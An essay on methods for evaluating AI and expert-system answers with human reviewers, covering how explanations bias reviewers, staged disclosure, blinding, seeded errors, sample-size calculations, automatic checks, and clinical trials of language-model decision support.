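Students corrected more of the model's mistakes when they saw its reasons, so the reasons did not just make them more willing to agree. This is probably because the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, not just the one it chose, which let students compare the arguments. The question also contained all the information they needed, so they could check each comment against the text.

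Even with the model's reasons, students failed to correct 52.5% of the wrong answers. They may have accepted fewer than that, because some may have rejected the model's answer and then chosen another wrong one. The result is also based on only four questions. The paper gives the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake and makes the evidence on corrections harder to judge.

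The researchers found no such benefit with puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. The 27 students solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap, left their accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8% but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

A separate group of 20 students saw written reasons for the puzzle answers and corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. This was the lowest rate for any form of help, though the differences between the forms were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that written reasons work less well for questions about shapes than for questions about arguments, because the reader has to translate the words back into a picture. The two sets of experiments also used different models and different kinds of reasons, so the task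 may not be the only cause. But a radiologist checking a paragraph about a scan has to do the same kind of translation, and can skip it by trusting the paragraph.

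## In what order should a reviewer see the case, the answer and the reason?

Reviewers often receive a case, the system's answer and its reason together and can read them in any order, but an evaluator can control the order. The reviewer who approved ceftriaxone alone might have noticed the rods if he had written his own prescription first, or if he had given his verdict before reading the system's reason about pneumococcus. Each order removes a different influence on the verdict, and each has a drawback.

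### Answering before seeing the answer

In MYCIN's meningitis trial, reviewers had to write down their own treatment before grading anyone else's. A reviewer who does this has to work through the case and think of at least one treatment unprompted, so she is more likely to notice when the system's answer differs from hers.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this safeguard on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI model's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the predictions and could revise what they had recorded. The model gave no reasons, only a confidence score for each finding and a red flag if the score reached 60%.

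| | AI shown from the start | Own findings first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

*Only for findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree.

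The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did four points better when it was wrong, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Agreeing less didn't help them overall, because the AI was more accurate (94%) than they were. Answering first seems to have made them less ready to agree, rather than better at recognising the AI's mistakes. A hospital might see no benefit in that, but an evaluator needs verdicts that don't depend on the system under test.

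After committing to a decision, the eight radiologists rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. In 65 of the 70, they moved towards the AI's answer.

Specialists don't always hold on to their first answers so firmly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made one estimate without help and another after seeing an AI system's. On average they moved 51% of the way towards the AI's estimate, so a pathologist who first said 30% and then saw the AI's estimate of 50% would typically finish at about 40%. They moved further under time pressure. The contrast with Fogliato's results may be partly because an estimate can move a little, whereas a radiologist has to report a finding or not. Answering first therefore doesn't reliably prevent a system's answer from influencing a reviewer, but it does record how far the reviewer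 moved.

That record also shows which changes were useful. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports separately on the questions that experts had first answered wrongly, where accepting the advice would help. When the AI advised on everything, acceptance on these questions fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the experiment. When it sometimes declined to advise, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Without the first answers, the researchers could not have told whether the experts who always received advice were becoming properly sceptical or rejecting corrections they needed.

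Even with this safeguard, a reason can still persuade a reviewer that an answer different from hers is an acceptable alternative. The safeguard also takes time. Fogliato and colleagues detected no extra time, but both of their groups had to diagnose every X-ray anyway. A reviewer who would otherwise only tick a box has to do considerably more work.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Blinding means hiding from reviewers which answers came from the system, as MYCIN's developers did by mixing its prescriptions with human ones in the same format. This removes prejudice for or against computers, but it requires people to answer every case too and gives reviewers more answers to grade.

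Some of the grading may be unnecessary. In a reanalysis described in *The Problem of Evaluation*, Letsinger found that the ten prescriptions for each meningitis case contained only 4.2 different treatments on average. If MYCIN's developers had shown each treatment once, reviewers would have graded about 42 prescriptions instead of 100. But the repeats were a useful check on the reviewers, because Letsinger found many of the inconsistent verdicts by comparing marks for identical treatments.

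In the 1990s, a group of German and American researchers developed blinding into a formal method. Jantke, Knauf and Abel (1997), in *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity*, took the idea from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that an examiner should question a hidden partner without knowing whether it is a person or a computer. They accepted that this might say little about intelligence, but thought it suited fields where the only available standard is what experts think. Their method has four steps:

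1. Every expert on a panel solves every test case, and so does the system. An expert may answer "unknown".
2. The organisers remove the names and shuffle the solutions to each case.
3. Every expert marks every solution, including their own, as correct or incorrect, and says whether they are sure. They may also decline to give a mark.
4. The organisers average the marks for the system's solutions, ignoring unsure ones and giving more weight to experts who seem competent on that case.

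With *n* experts and *m* cases, the panel has to give *n* × *m* × (*n* + 1) marks. Five experts and 42 cases would require 1,260 marks.

The weights are the most questionable part. One third of an expert's weight on a case depends on how colleagues marked the expert's solution. The rest depends equally on four things: whether the expert was willing to answer and give marks, was sure when marking others, marked their own solution correct, and was sure about that mark. Suppose an expert is willing and sure throughout but gives a wrong solution, which all the colleagues confidently reject. If the expert sees a better solution and marks their own incorrect, their weight is 3/6, or 0.50. If the expert marks their own solution correct, their weight is 4/6, or 0.67, so the system's score depends more on the expert's opinion when they fail to recognise their mistake.

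Jantke and colleagues acknowledge that an expert can't detect a mistake in the system if he shares it. This matters more in later versions of the method. In *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000), the developers use the marks to rewrite the system. If the experts prefer another solution, the method replaces the rule that produced the system's solution. A faulty rule stays in place if the experts accept its results. *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002) presents the whole process in five steps, from creating test cases to improving the rules.

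The experts in this method see only solutions, so reasons can't sway them. But if reviewers are also asked to judge a system's reasoning, hiding who wrote each answer is not enough. A rule trace would reveal that the answer came from a machine, and a fluent explanation could persuade a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote it.

### Grading the diagnosis before the reasoning

Chandrasekaran wanted evaluators to measure the structure of a program's reasoning as well as the accuracy of its diagnoses. To do both without letting the reasoning influence the verdict on the diagnosis, an evaluator can have people and the program diagnose the same cases, then divide the work between two groups of experts:

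1. The first group recodes the human and machine output into a common form, so that the wording doesn't reveal where it came from.
2. The second group grades the diagnoses.
3. Only then does the second group grade the reasoning.

In staged disclosure, reviewers record a verdict on the answer before they see the reason. The reason can't change that verdict as long as reviewers can't go back and revise it.

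But graders can still learn part of the reason if they receive supporting evidence along with the diagnoses, because choosing evidence is a form of argument. If the output in the ceftriaxone case listed "fever, stiff neck, confusion" in support of pneumococcal meningitis, every item would be true, but the list would draw the reviewer's attention away from the rods. Showing only the diagnosis in the first stage avoids this. Reviewers already have the evidence in the case notes, where nobody has selected it to support a conclusion.

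The recoding creates a smaller risk. An expert who rewrites a clumsy argument may improve it without meaning to, or drop a qualification that would have alerted a careful reader. The evaluator can check for this by having two people independently recode some of the same output.

The answer itself can still sway reviewers, since they see it in the first stage. To guard against this, the evaluator can combine staged disclosure with answering first, so that the reviewer sees the case, writes an answer, judges the system's answer, and then reads the reason. This requires another verdict for every answer, and few evaluators in the 1980s went to nearly this much trouble. Balci and Smith (1986), in *Validation of Expert System Performance*, described most validation of expert systems as ad hoc and informal.

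### Can reviewers give the reason its own score?

A simpler alternative is to show reviewers everything at once but ask for separate scores for the answer and the reason. A pilot study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that reviewers would find it hard to score the two independently.

The systems in the pilot decided whether one statement follows from another, and explained their decisions. *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021) reports that six judges rated how easy the explanations were to understand on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was about 0.4, meaning that about 40% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the explanations. The rest came from differences between judges and from chance. More than half of the explanations received both a rating of "poor" or "very poor" and a rating of "good" or "very good". Thirty-two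 received all five ratings.

*Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same exercise. In one example, the systems had to decide whether the statement that Eadweard Muybridge "had earlier developed an invention he called the Zoopraxiscope" implied that he invented it. All the systems that gave explanations correctly answered yes. One explained that both statements relate Muybridge to the Zoopraxiscope, and that "invention" is similar in form to "invented". The six judges rated how compelling this explanation was, giving it 4, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 2 out of 5.

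The judges saw the correct answer on screen before the explanations, so they weren't disagreeing about whether the system was right. The answers weren't especially contentious either. Two NIST assessors independently decided whether each of 800 statements followed, was contradicted or was left open, and they agreed on 83%.

The judges gave separate scores for how understandable and how correct an explanation was, but they found the two hard to separate, and presentation affected the correctness scores. Judges with more mathematical training often preferred explanations in mathematical notation, while those with little strongly disliked them, and this affected both scores. If judges who already know the right answer can't separate presentation from correctness, reviewers who are still deciding whether an answer is right probably can't either. Asking for two scores on one form is therefore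 a weak substitute for showing reviewers the answer and the reason at different times.

Scores for reasons can still be useful if evaluators average enough of them. If the correlation of 0.4 applies to a single judge's ratings, the average of six judges has a reliability of

(6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

The NIST judges stood in for ordinary users, so specialists rating reasons in their own field might agree more. But they would also need to score the reason separately from the answer. Voorhees noted that systems reached correct answers through faulty reasoning "uncomfortably often". One system inferred that Muybridge invented the Zoopraxiscope on the grounds that developing something means manufacturing it, and manufacturing means roughly the same as inventing. A reviewer should accept that answer and give the reason a low score.

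### Giving wrong answers good reasons

None of these guards shows whether reviewers would catch a mistake, because the system may make few during the test. To test this, an evaluator can plant answers known to be wrong, called seeded errors, among the test items.

In *DramaGrow*, Zhang and Su (2026) used seeded errors to test AI models that judge scripts for short television dramas. In some scripts they planted an error that anyone could check against the story's outline, such as a character acting on a secret that nobody had told them, and changed nothing else. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered script and passed the original, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. An evaluator can test human reviewers the same way by showing the wrong version of an answer to some and the right version to others, since a reviewer who saw both would easily guess what had changed.

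Even planted errors need checking. Zhang and Su also made 60 changes meant to lower the quality of the writing, such as making dialogue less natural. For 30 of these changes, five people compared the original and altered versions without knowing which was which, and a majority confirmed the intended loss of quality in 27 of the 30. Similarly, a prescription that an evaluator has altered to make it wrong may turn out to be defensible.

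Seeded errors also need reasons as good as those for right answers. Otherwise reviewers can reject the wrong answers by spotting weak arguments, and the evaluator will underestimate how much harm a good argument can do. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues had this limitation, because its heatmaps gave implausible reasons for wrong diagnoses. The evaluator can instead have the same person or language model argue for right and wrong answers at similar length. Several raters who don't know which answers are right can then score how convincing each argument is, and the evaluator can match the arguments for right and wrong answers on their average scores. The NIST results suggest that one or two raters would not be enough.

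Matching is meant to make the test hard. In the formula from Bayes' theorem, it makes *a* equal to *b*, so a reason's plausibility is no evidence of whether the answer is right. Only facts that the reviewer can check help. In practice, a system may give somewhat weaker reasons for its mistakes than for its correct answers, so reviewers might do better than the test suggests. To estimate how well reviewers would do in everyday use, an evaluator should also include the system's own mistakes, with the reasons it gave for them.

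### How many reviewers does a test need?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether reasons raise the false acceptance rate from 30% to 45%. One group of reviewers sees the answers alone, and another sees them with reasons. The evaluator will accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If every verdict were independent, the number of verdicts on wrong answers needed in each group would be

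*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.45 and *p̄* is their average, 0.375. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is about 162.

But one reviewer's verdicts are not independent, because some reviewers are generally more lenient than others. In this setting, the intraclass correlation measures how alike the same reviewer's verdicts are. If it is 0.1 and each reviewer judges 10 wrong answers, the evaluator has to multiply the number of verdicts by

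1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

That makes about 308 verdicts, or 31 reviewers in each group and 62 altogether. Eight reviewers, as in MYCIN's last trial, would be far too few. With four in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 29 percentage points either way.

Having each reviewer judge more wrong answers reduces the number of reviewers needed, but only up to a point. With 20 wrong answers each, the test would need 24 reviewers per group, and with 40 it would need 20. However many answers they judged, it would need at least 17. Smaller effects take many more reviewers to detect. To find a rise from 30% to 37.5%, the evaluator would need about 119 reviewers per group, with 10 wrong answers each.

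Another way to use fewer reviewers is to have each one judge five wrong answers with reasons and five without. A reviewer's general leniency then affects both conditions equally, and about 30 reviewers in total would be enough if leniency is the only thing linking each reviewer's verdicts. However, good reasons early in the session may make a reviewer more generous to later answers without reasons.

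### The full protocol

With 62 reviewers in two groups, the test could run as follows:

1. A separate panel decides the right answer to each case from the notes alone, before the review begins.
2. The evaluator prepares 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones, some written by people and some by the system, all in the same format and with reasons of matched quality.
3. Each reviewer receives a random selection of 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, each to a different case.
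4. For each case, the reviewer reads the notes and records an answer, which the software locks.
5. Reviewers in one group then see the answer alone and give a verdict. Those in the other group see the answer with its reason and give a verdict.
6. Reviewers who saw the answer alone now see the reason and give a second verdict. The software keeps both.

The pool of 40 wrong answers matters because one unusually persuasive reason could distort the result if every reviewer judged the same ten. The calculation above does not account for this, so 62 reviewers is a minimum.

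Zhang and Su's human raters averaged about five minutes per answer. At that rate, the review would take 155 hours of the reviewers' time, and recording their own answers and second verdicts would probably add more. Evaluators can save time by asking few other questions. MYCIN's developers got their meningitis forms back in less than half the time of the previous trial after they cut the number of questions and used a checklist.

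Suppose the first verdicts come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Right answers accepted (of 620) | Wrong answers accepted (of 310) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 465 (75%) | 93 (30%) |
| Answer with reason | 527 (85%) | 140 (45%) |

Discriminability, d′, is about 1.2 in both groups, while the criterion, c, falls from −0.08 to −0.46. The reasons have made reviewers more willing to accept answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

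### What about right answers that look wrong?

The main objection to hiding reasons is that reviewers will reject answers that are right but unusual. Suppose a patient has Listeria meningitis and a severe allergy to penicillin. Ampicillin, the usual treatment, is a penicillin and could be dangerous, so the system recommends co-trimoxazole, which doctors seldom use for meningitis. A reviewer who has overlooked the allergy may reject co-trimoxazole as a mistake. If she sees the allergy given as the reason, she can check the notes and change her mind.

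The objection would be decisive if the first verdict were the only one. With staged disclosure, the reviewer has a chance to reconsider, and the evaluator can see what the reason changed. In the invented test, reviewers who first saw the answer alone rejected 155 right answers. After reading the reasons, they might change their verdicts as follows:

| | Rejected, then accepted | Accepted, then rejected |
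|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 22 | 9 |

Staged disclosure shows that 86 verdicts changed. Judged against the reference standard, 59 of the changes were corrections (50 + 9) and 27 were new mistakes (22 + 5). The reasons led reviewers to accept almost a third of the right answers they had rejected, but also raised the false acceptance rate from 30% to 34%. The evaluator can report the scores from before and after reviewers saw the reasons, so that readers can decide whether the corrections justify the new mistakes. They may not if wrong answers can kill patients.

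These second verdicts probably understate how persuasive the reasons are. Fogliato's radiologists rarely revised their decisions, and a reviewer who has just rejected an answer may be reluctant to accept it a minute later. The protocol therefore needs the other group, which sees the reason before giving any verdict. In the invented results, that group accepts 45% of the wrong answers.

Some verdicts would also change without any new information. Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005), in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, tried the Turing-test method on choosing wine to go with dinner. Three experts judged 42 cases over four sessions. Many cases appeared more than once, and all three experts changed their opinions on a remarkable number of them. An evaluator should therefore ask for some second verdicts without showing a reason, and compare how often those change with how often verdicts change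 after reviewers see one.

The reference standard can also be wrong about unusual answers. If the panel that set it missed the allergy too, co-trimoxazole would count as a wrong answer, and a reviewer who was right to switch to accepting it would appear to have made a new mistake. When several reviewers change their verdicts in the same direction, the panel should look at the case again. The evaluator can point the panel to the allergy in the patient's notes without showing it the system's argument.

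## What can be checked without relying on a reviewer's opinion?

A plausible explanation can persuade even careful reviewers to accept a poor answer. Some checks avoid this problem by ignoring the explanation. Rushby's 1988 report for NASA describes several that a computer can carry out. People still have to decide what to check, but they can do so before they see any of the system's answers.

### Setting a limit on how bad an answer can be

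Rushby distinguishes how well a system should perform (desired competency) from how badly it is allowed to perform (minimum competency). Desired competency is often hard to state more exactly than "as good as the factory's experts", but minimum competency can sometimes be stated exactly enough for a program to test.

His example is AALPS, an expert system from the research institute SRI that planned how to load an army's tanks and helicopters onto transport aircraft. It is very hard to tell whether a loading plan is the best possible. But every plan has to keep the aircraft balanced at every stage of unloading, even while the crew moves heavy equipment in flight and drops it by parachute. A second program can test this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

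Suppose an aircraft weighs 40 tonnes empty, and its centre of gravity must stay within 0.5 metres of a certain point (the figures are invented). It carries two 5-tonne vehicles, one 4 metres in front of the point and one 4 metres behind it. The crew will drop the rear vehicle from a ramp 10 metres behind the point.

| Stage | Calculation | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | (5 × 4 − 5 × 4) / 50 | 0 m |
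| Rear vehicle on the ramp | (5 × 4 − 5 × 10) / 50 | 0.60 m behind |
| After the drop | (5 × 4) / 45 | 0.44 m in front |

The plan fails while the vehicle is on the ramp. A reviewer who read that "the two vehicles balance each other" might have accepted the plan, because the statement is true at take-off.

Passing such a test doesn't make a plan good. A plan that left both vehicles on the ground would pass. The test also covers only what someone thought to require. A hospital could require that any patient with Gram-positive rods in the spinal fluid receive a drug that works against Listeria, and a program would then reject ceftriaxone alone, whatever explanation came with it. But this would work only if someone had thought of Listeria in advance and the laboratory result had been entered correctly.

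Rushby nevertheless believed that, for serious applications, guarantees about how badly a system can perform might matter more than informal evidence of how well it performs.

### Planting faults in a circuit

In some fields an evaluator can create cases with known answers. Engineers have accurate mathematical models of electrical circuits, so they can easily calculate the symptoms of a given fault. Working backwards from symptoms to faults is much harder. A circuit of 100 components has 161,700 possible combinations of three broken components. An expert system is useful here because it can find a likely fault without trying every combination.

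To test it, the evaluator puts a fault into the model, calculates the symptoms, gives them to the expert system and compares its diagnosis with the planted fault. This is called fault injection. A computer can repeat it thousands of times. (Seeded errors, by contrast, test the reviewers.)

Different faults can cause the same symptoms. A dead battery and a broken bulb both leave a torch dark, so a system that diagnoses a dead battery when the evaluator has broken the bulb has given a sensible answer. The evaluator can allow for this by putting the diagnosed fault into the model and checking whether it produces the same symptoms.

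A bigger limitation is that the test repeats any errors or omissions in the model. If the model leaves out corrosion that interrupts the current only in damp weather, the test will never include it. Medicine has no comparable model of the whole body. Rushby thought that evaluators of medical diagnosis systems almost certainly had to compare them with human experts, although they might be able to use a very simple formula instead.

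### Can the system beat simple addition?

The formula is a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest version all the weights are equal. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. One has an admission test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. To put the two measures on the same scale, the evaluator subtracts the average for all applicants from each figure and divides by the standard deviation. If the averages are 700 and 3.5 and the standard deviations are 50 and 0.2 (invented figures), the applicants' totals are

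(750 − 700)/50 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.2 = 0

(680 − 700)/50 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.2 = 0.6,

so the model ranks the second applicant higher.

Dawes compared the predictions of such models with people's predictions. The figures below are correlations between each set of predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

| Prediction | People, on average | Random weights | Equal weights |
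|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, from 10 measures | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Even the random weights did better than people, as long as each measure counted in the right direction.

According to Dawes, the people who scored 0.37 were 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon, who were predicting the grades of psychology students at the University of Illinois. Rushby describes them as expert judges, but their score doesn't show that an equal-weight model beats specialists. The psychiatric predictions are better evidence because 29 clinical psychologists made them. The gap between the judges and the model was smaller there, but only five of the 29 did better than the model.

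In another experiment, 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out the 30 firms in a group of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features they had recorded did. One explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. An evaluator might therefore learn more by asking reviewers for specific findings as well as an overall verdict.

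Rushby suggests using a linear model as a minimum standard. A complex expert system that can't clearly beat it has little point. The comparison works best when a higher value on each measure always favors the same conclusion, as higher test scores usually do when predicting grades. It's less useful for choosing antibiotics, where the answer is a combination of drugs and one laboratory finding can change what all the others mean. A system that beats the linear model may still not be good enough to use.

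### Changing the case slightly

An evaluator can also change small details of a case and run the system again. If a trivial change leads to a very different answer, the answer may depend on something irrelevant. Expert-judged cases are expensive, and Rushby points out that this method gets more out of them. Twenty variations on each of MYCIN's ten meningitis cases would have produced 200 more answers to examine, without more forms for the reviewers to fill out.

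The method assumes that similar cases should have similar answers, which Rushby warns can be dangerous. For example, MYCIN was right to apply different rules on tetracycline to a seven-year-old and an eight-year-old. The evaluator should therefore ask experts beforehand which changes to a case ought to change the answer.

The evaluator can also use that list to look for answers that stay the same when they should change. In the meningitis example, the evaluator could replace the Gram-positive rods with Gram-negative cocci, which point to meningococcus. If the system still recommends ceftriaxone alone, it has given the same prescription for two infections that need different drugs, and probably did not use the laboratory report.

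A stable answer can still be wrong. A system that prescribed ceftriaxone for everyone would not change its answer when an irrelevant detail was added. Language models can give different answers to the same case, so the evaluator should run the original case several times before changing anything, to see how much the answers vary. Rushby recommended a similar check for rule-based systems, because the order in which they apply their rules can affect the result.

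### What confirmed outcomes can settle

Sometimes later events show whether an answer was right. A mechanic takes the engine apart and finds the broken part, or a laboratory grows an organism that the prescribed drug can't kill.

MYCIN's meningitis trial included a measure that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions, the number of prescriptions that missed a treatable infection. Yu and colleagues counted seven, five of them for one patient with tuberculous meningitis. Only five of the ten prescribers missed anything, so all five must have missed the tuberculosis, and the medical student must have made the other two mistakes. Without that patient, only the student would have missed a treatable infection.

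The count was objective, but it barely distinguished MYCIN from the specialists. The reviewers' verdicts differed more from one prescriber to another, partly because reviewers could also consider other infections the patient might easily have had.

The reviewers could be wrong about tuberculosis too. Yu and colleagues mention a case in which most reviewers agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs but two marked it not acceptable. This was probably the patient who had tuberculosis, and if so, those two rejected a treatment that the confirmed diagnosis supported.

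The organism the laboratory finds is a much more reliable guide to whether a treatment was right than whether the patient recovers. Suppose doctors choose the right treatment for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 20% of those patients die anyway. The other 100 receive the wrong treatment, and 40% of them die. Although the wrong treatment is twice as deadly, 180 of the 220 deaths follow the right one, so an evaluator who counted every death as a mistake would be wrong about 82% of them. Comparing death rates in large groups would reveal the difference between the treatments, provided the groups were otherwise similar.

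### Two trials in African clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients in 16 Kenyan clinics did better when clinicians had advice from a language model. An earlier study of 39,849 patient visits in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found that an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. The new trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without the model's advice.

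Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

The experts may still have been right. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Most patients recovered with or without the tool, so there were few failures to prevent. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Even the main outcome depended partly on opinion, because experts decided which events counted as treatment failures.

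Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used laboratory tests as well as opinions. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers examined patients, wrote care plans, and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Academic doctors graded the plans for 59 patients from written notes. The researchers chose these patients for the harm, or the change in harm, that the physicians had seen in the plans, so they were not typical.

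| Measure | Before AI feedback | After AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, according to academic doctors (59 patients) | 63% | 48% |
| Plans with an error, according to on-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | 90% |
| Plans with an error, according to on-site physicians (450 patients) | 64% | 63% |
| Wrong treatment decisions for malaria, urinary infection or anaemia, according to laboratory tests | 7.4% | 7.0% |

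Only the academic doctors saw a statistically significant improvement. The health workers were even more enthusiastic, and said the feedback had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

The laboratory results give little support to that enthusiasm. After the feedback, the health workers' plans included 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, but these would have found only one extra case of each. The health workers also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. For the patient who would have tested positive, the language model had advised making sure the test was positive before treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

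But the three laboratory tests can't show which group of doctors was right, because the doctors seem to have disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which none of the tests measures. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have learned from talking to patients that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work. The on-site physicians were not a perfect standard either, since they had not ordered tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

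The trial shows that specialists who read a record can approve of changes that make little difference to a colleague who has met the patient. It doesn't show that explanations misled anyone, because none of the graders had to judge the language model's reasons.

### Using checks to decide what reviewers should read

Reviewers can judge almost anything but have limited time, so automatic checks, which are easy to run but narrow, can help select the cases they examine. Rushby suggested using a linear model for this. When the model and the expert system agree, the evaluator accepts the answer or has experts look at only a random sample of such cases. When they disagree, an expert examines the case. The evaluator can also send reviewers cases where the answer is unstable or fails a minimum requirement.

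Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the checks flag 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Reviewers judge all 160 flagged answers and a random 100 of the other 840, so they give 260 verdicts instead of 1,000. If they find all 70 flagged mistakes and four more in the sample, the estimated total is

70 + (840/100) × 4 ≈ 104,

with a margin of error of about 30 either way. The evaluator must not report the error rate among flagged answers as the system's own, because 44% of those answers are wrong compared with 10% overall.

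The random sample is essential because a check can miss the same errors as the system. If neither the expert system nor the linear model accounts for a patient's allergies, both may recommend the same dangerous prescription.

A good reason can still persuade reviewers to accept a flagged answer, so staged disclosure is still needed. The evaluator should also mix flagged and unflagged answers, since a reviewer who knows that an answer has failed a check is probably more likely to reject it. Once the reviewer has recorded a verdict on ceftriaxone alone, the evaluator can reveal that the prescription includes no drug active against Listeria, and the reviewer can then check the laboratory report again for the rods.
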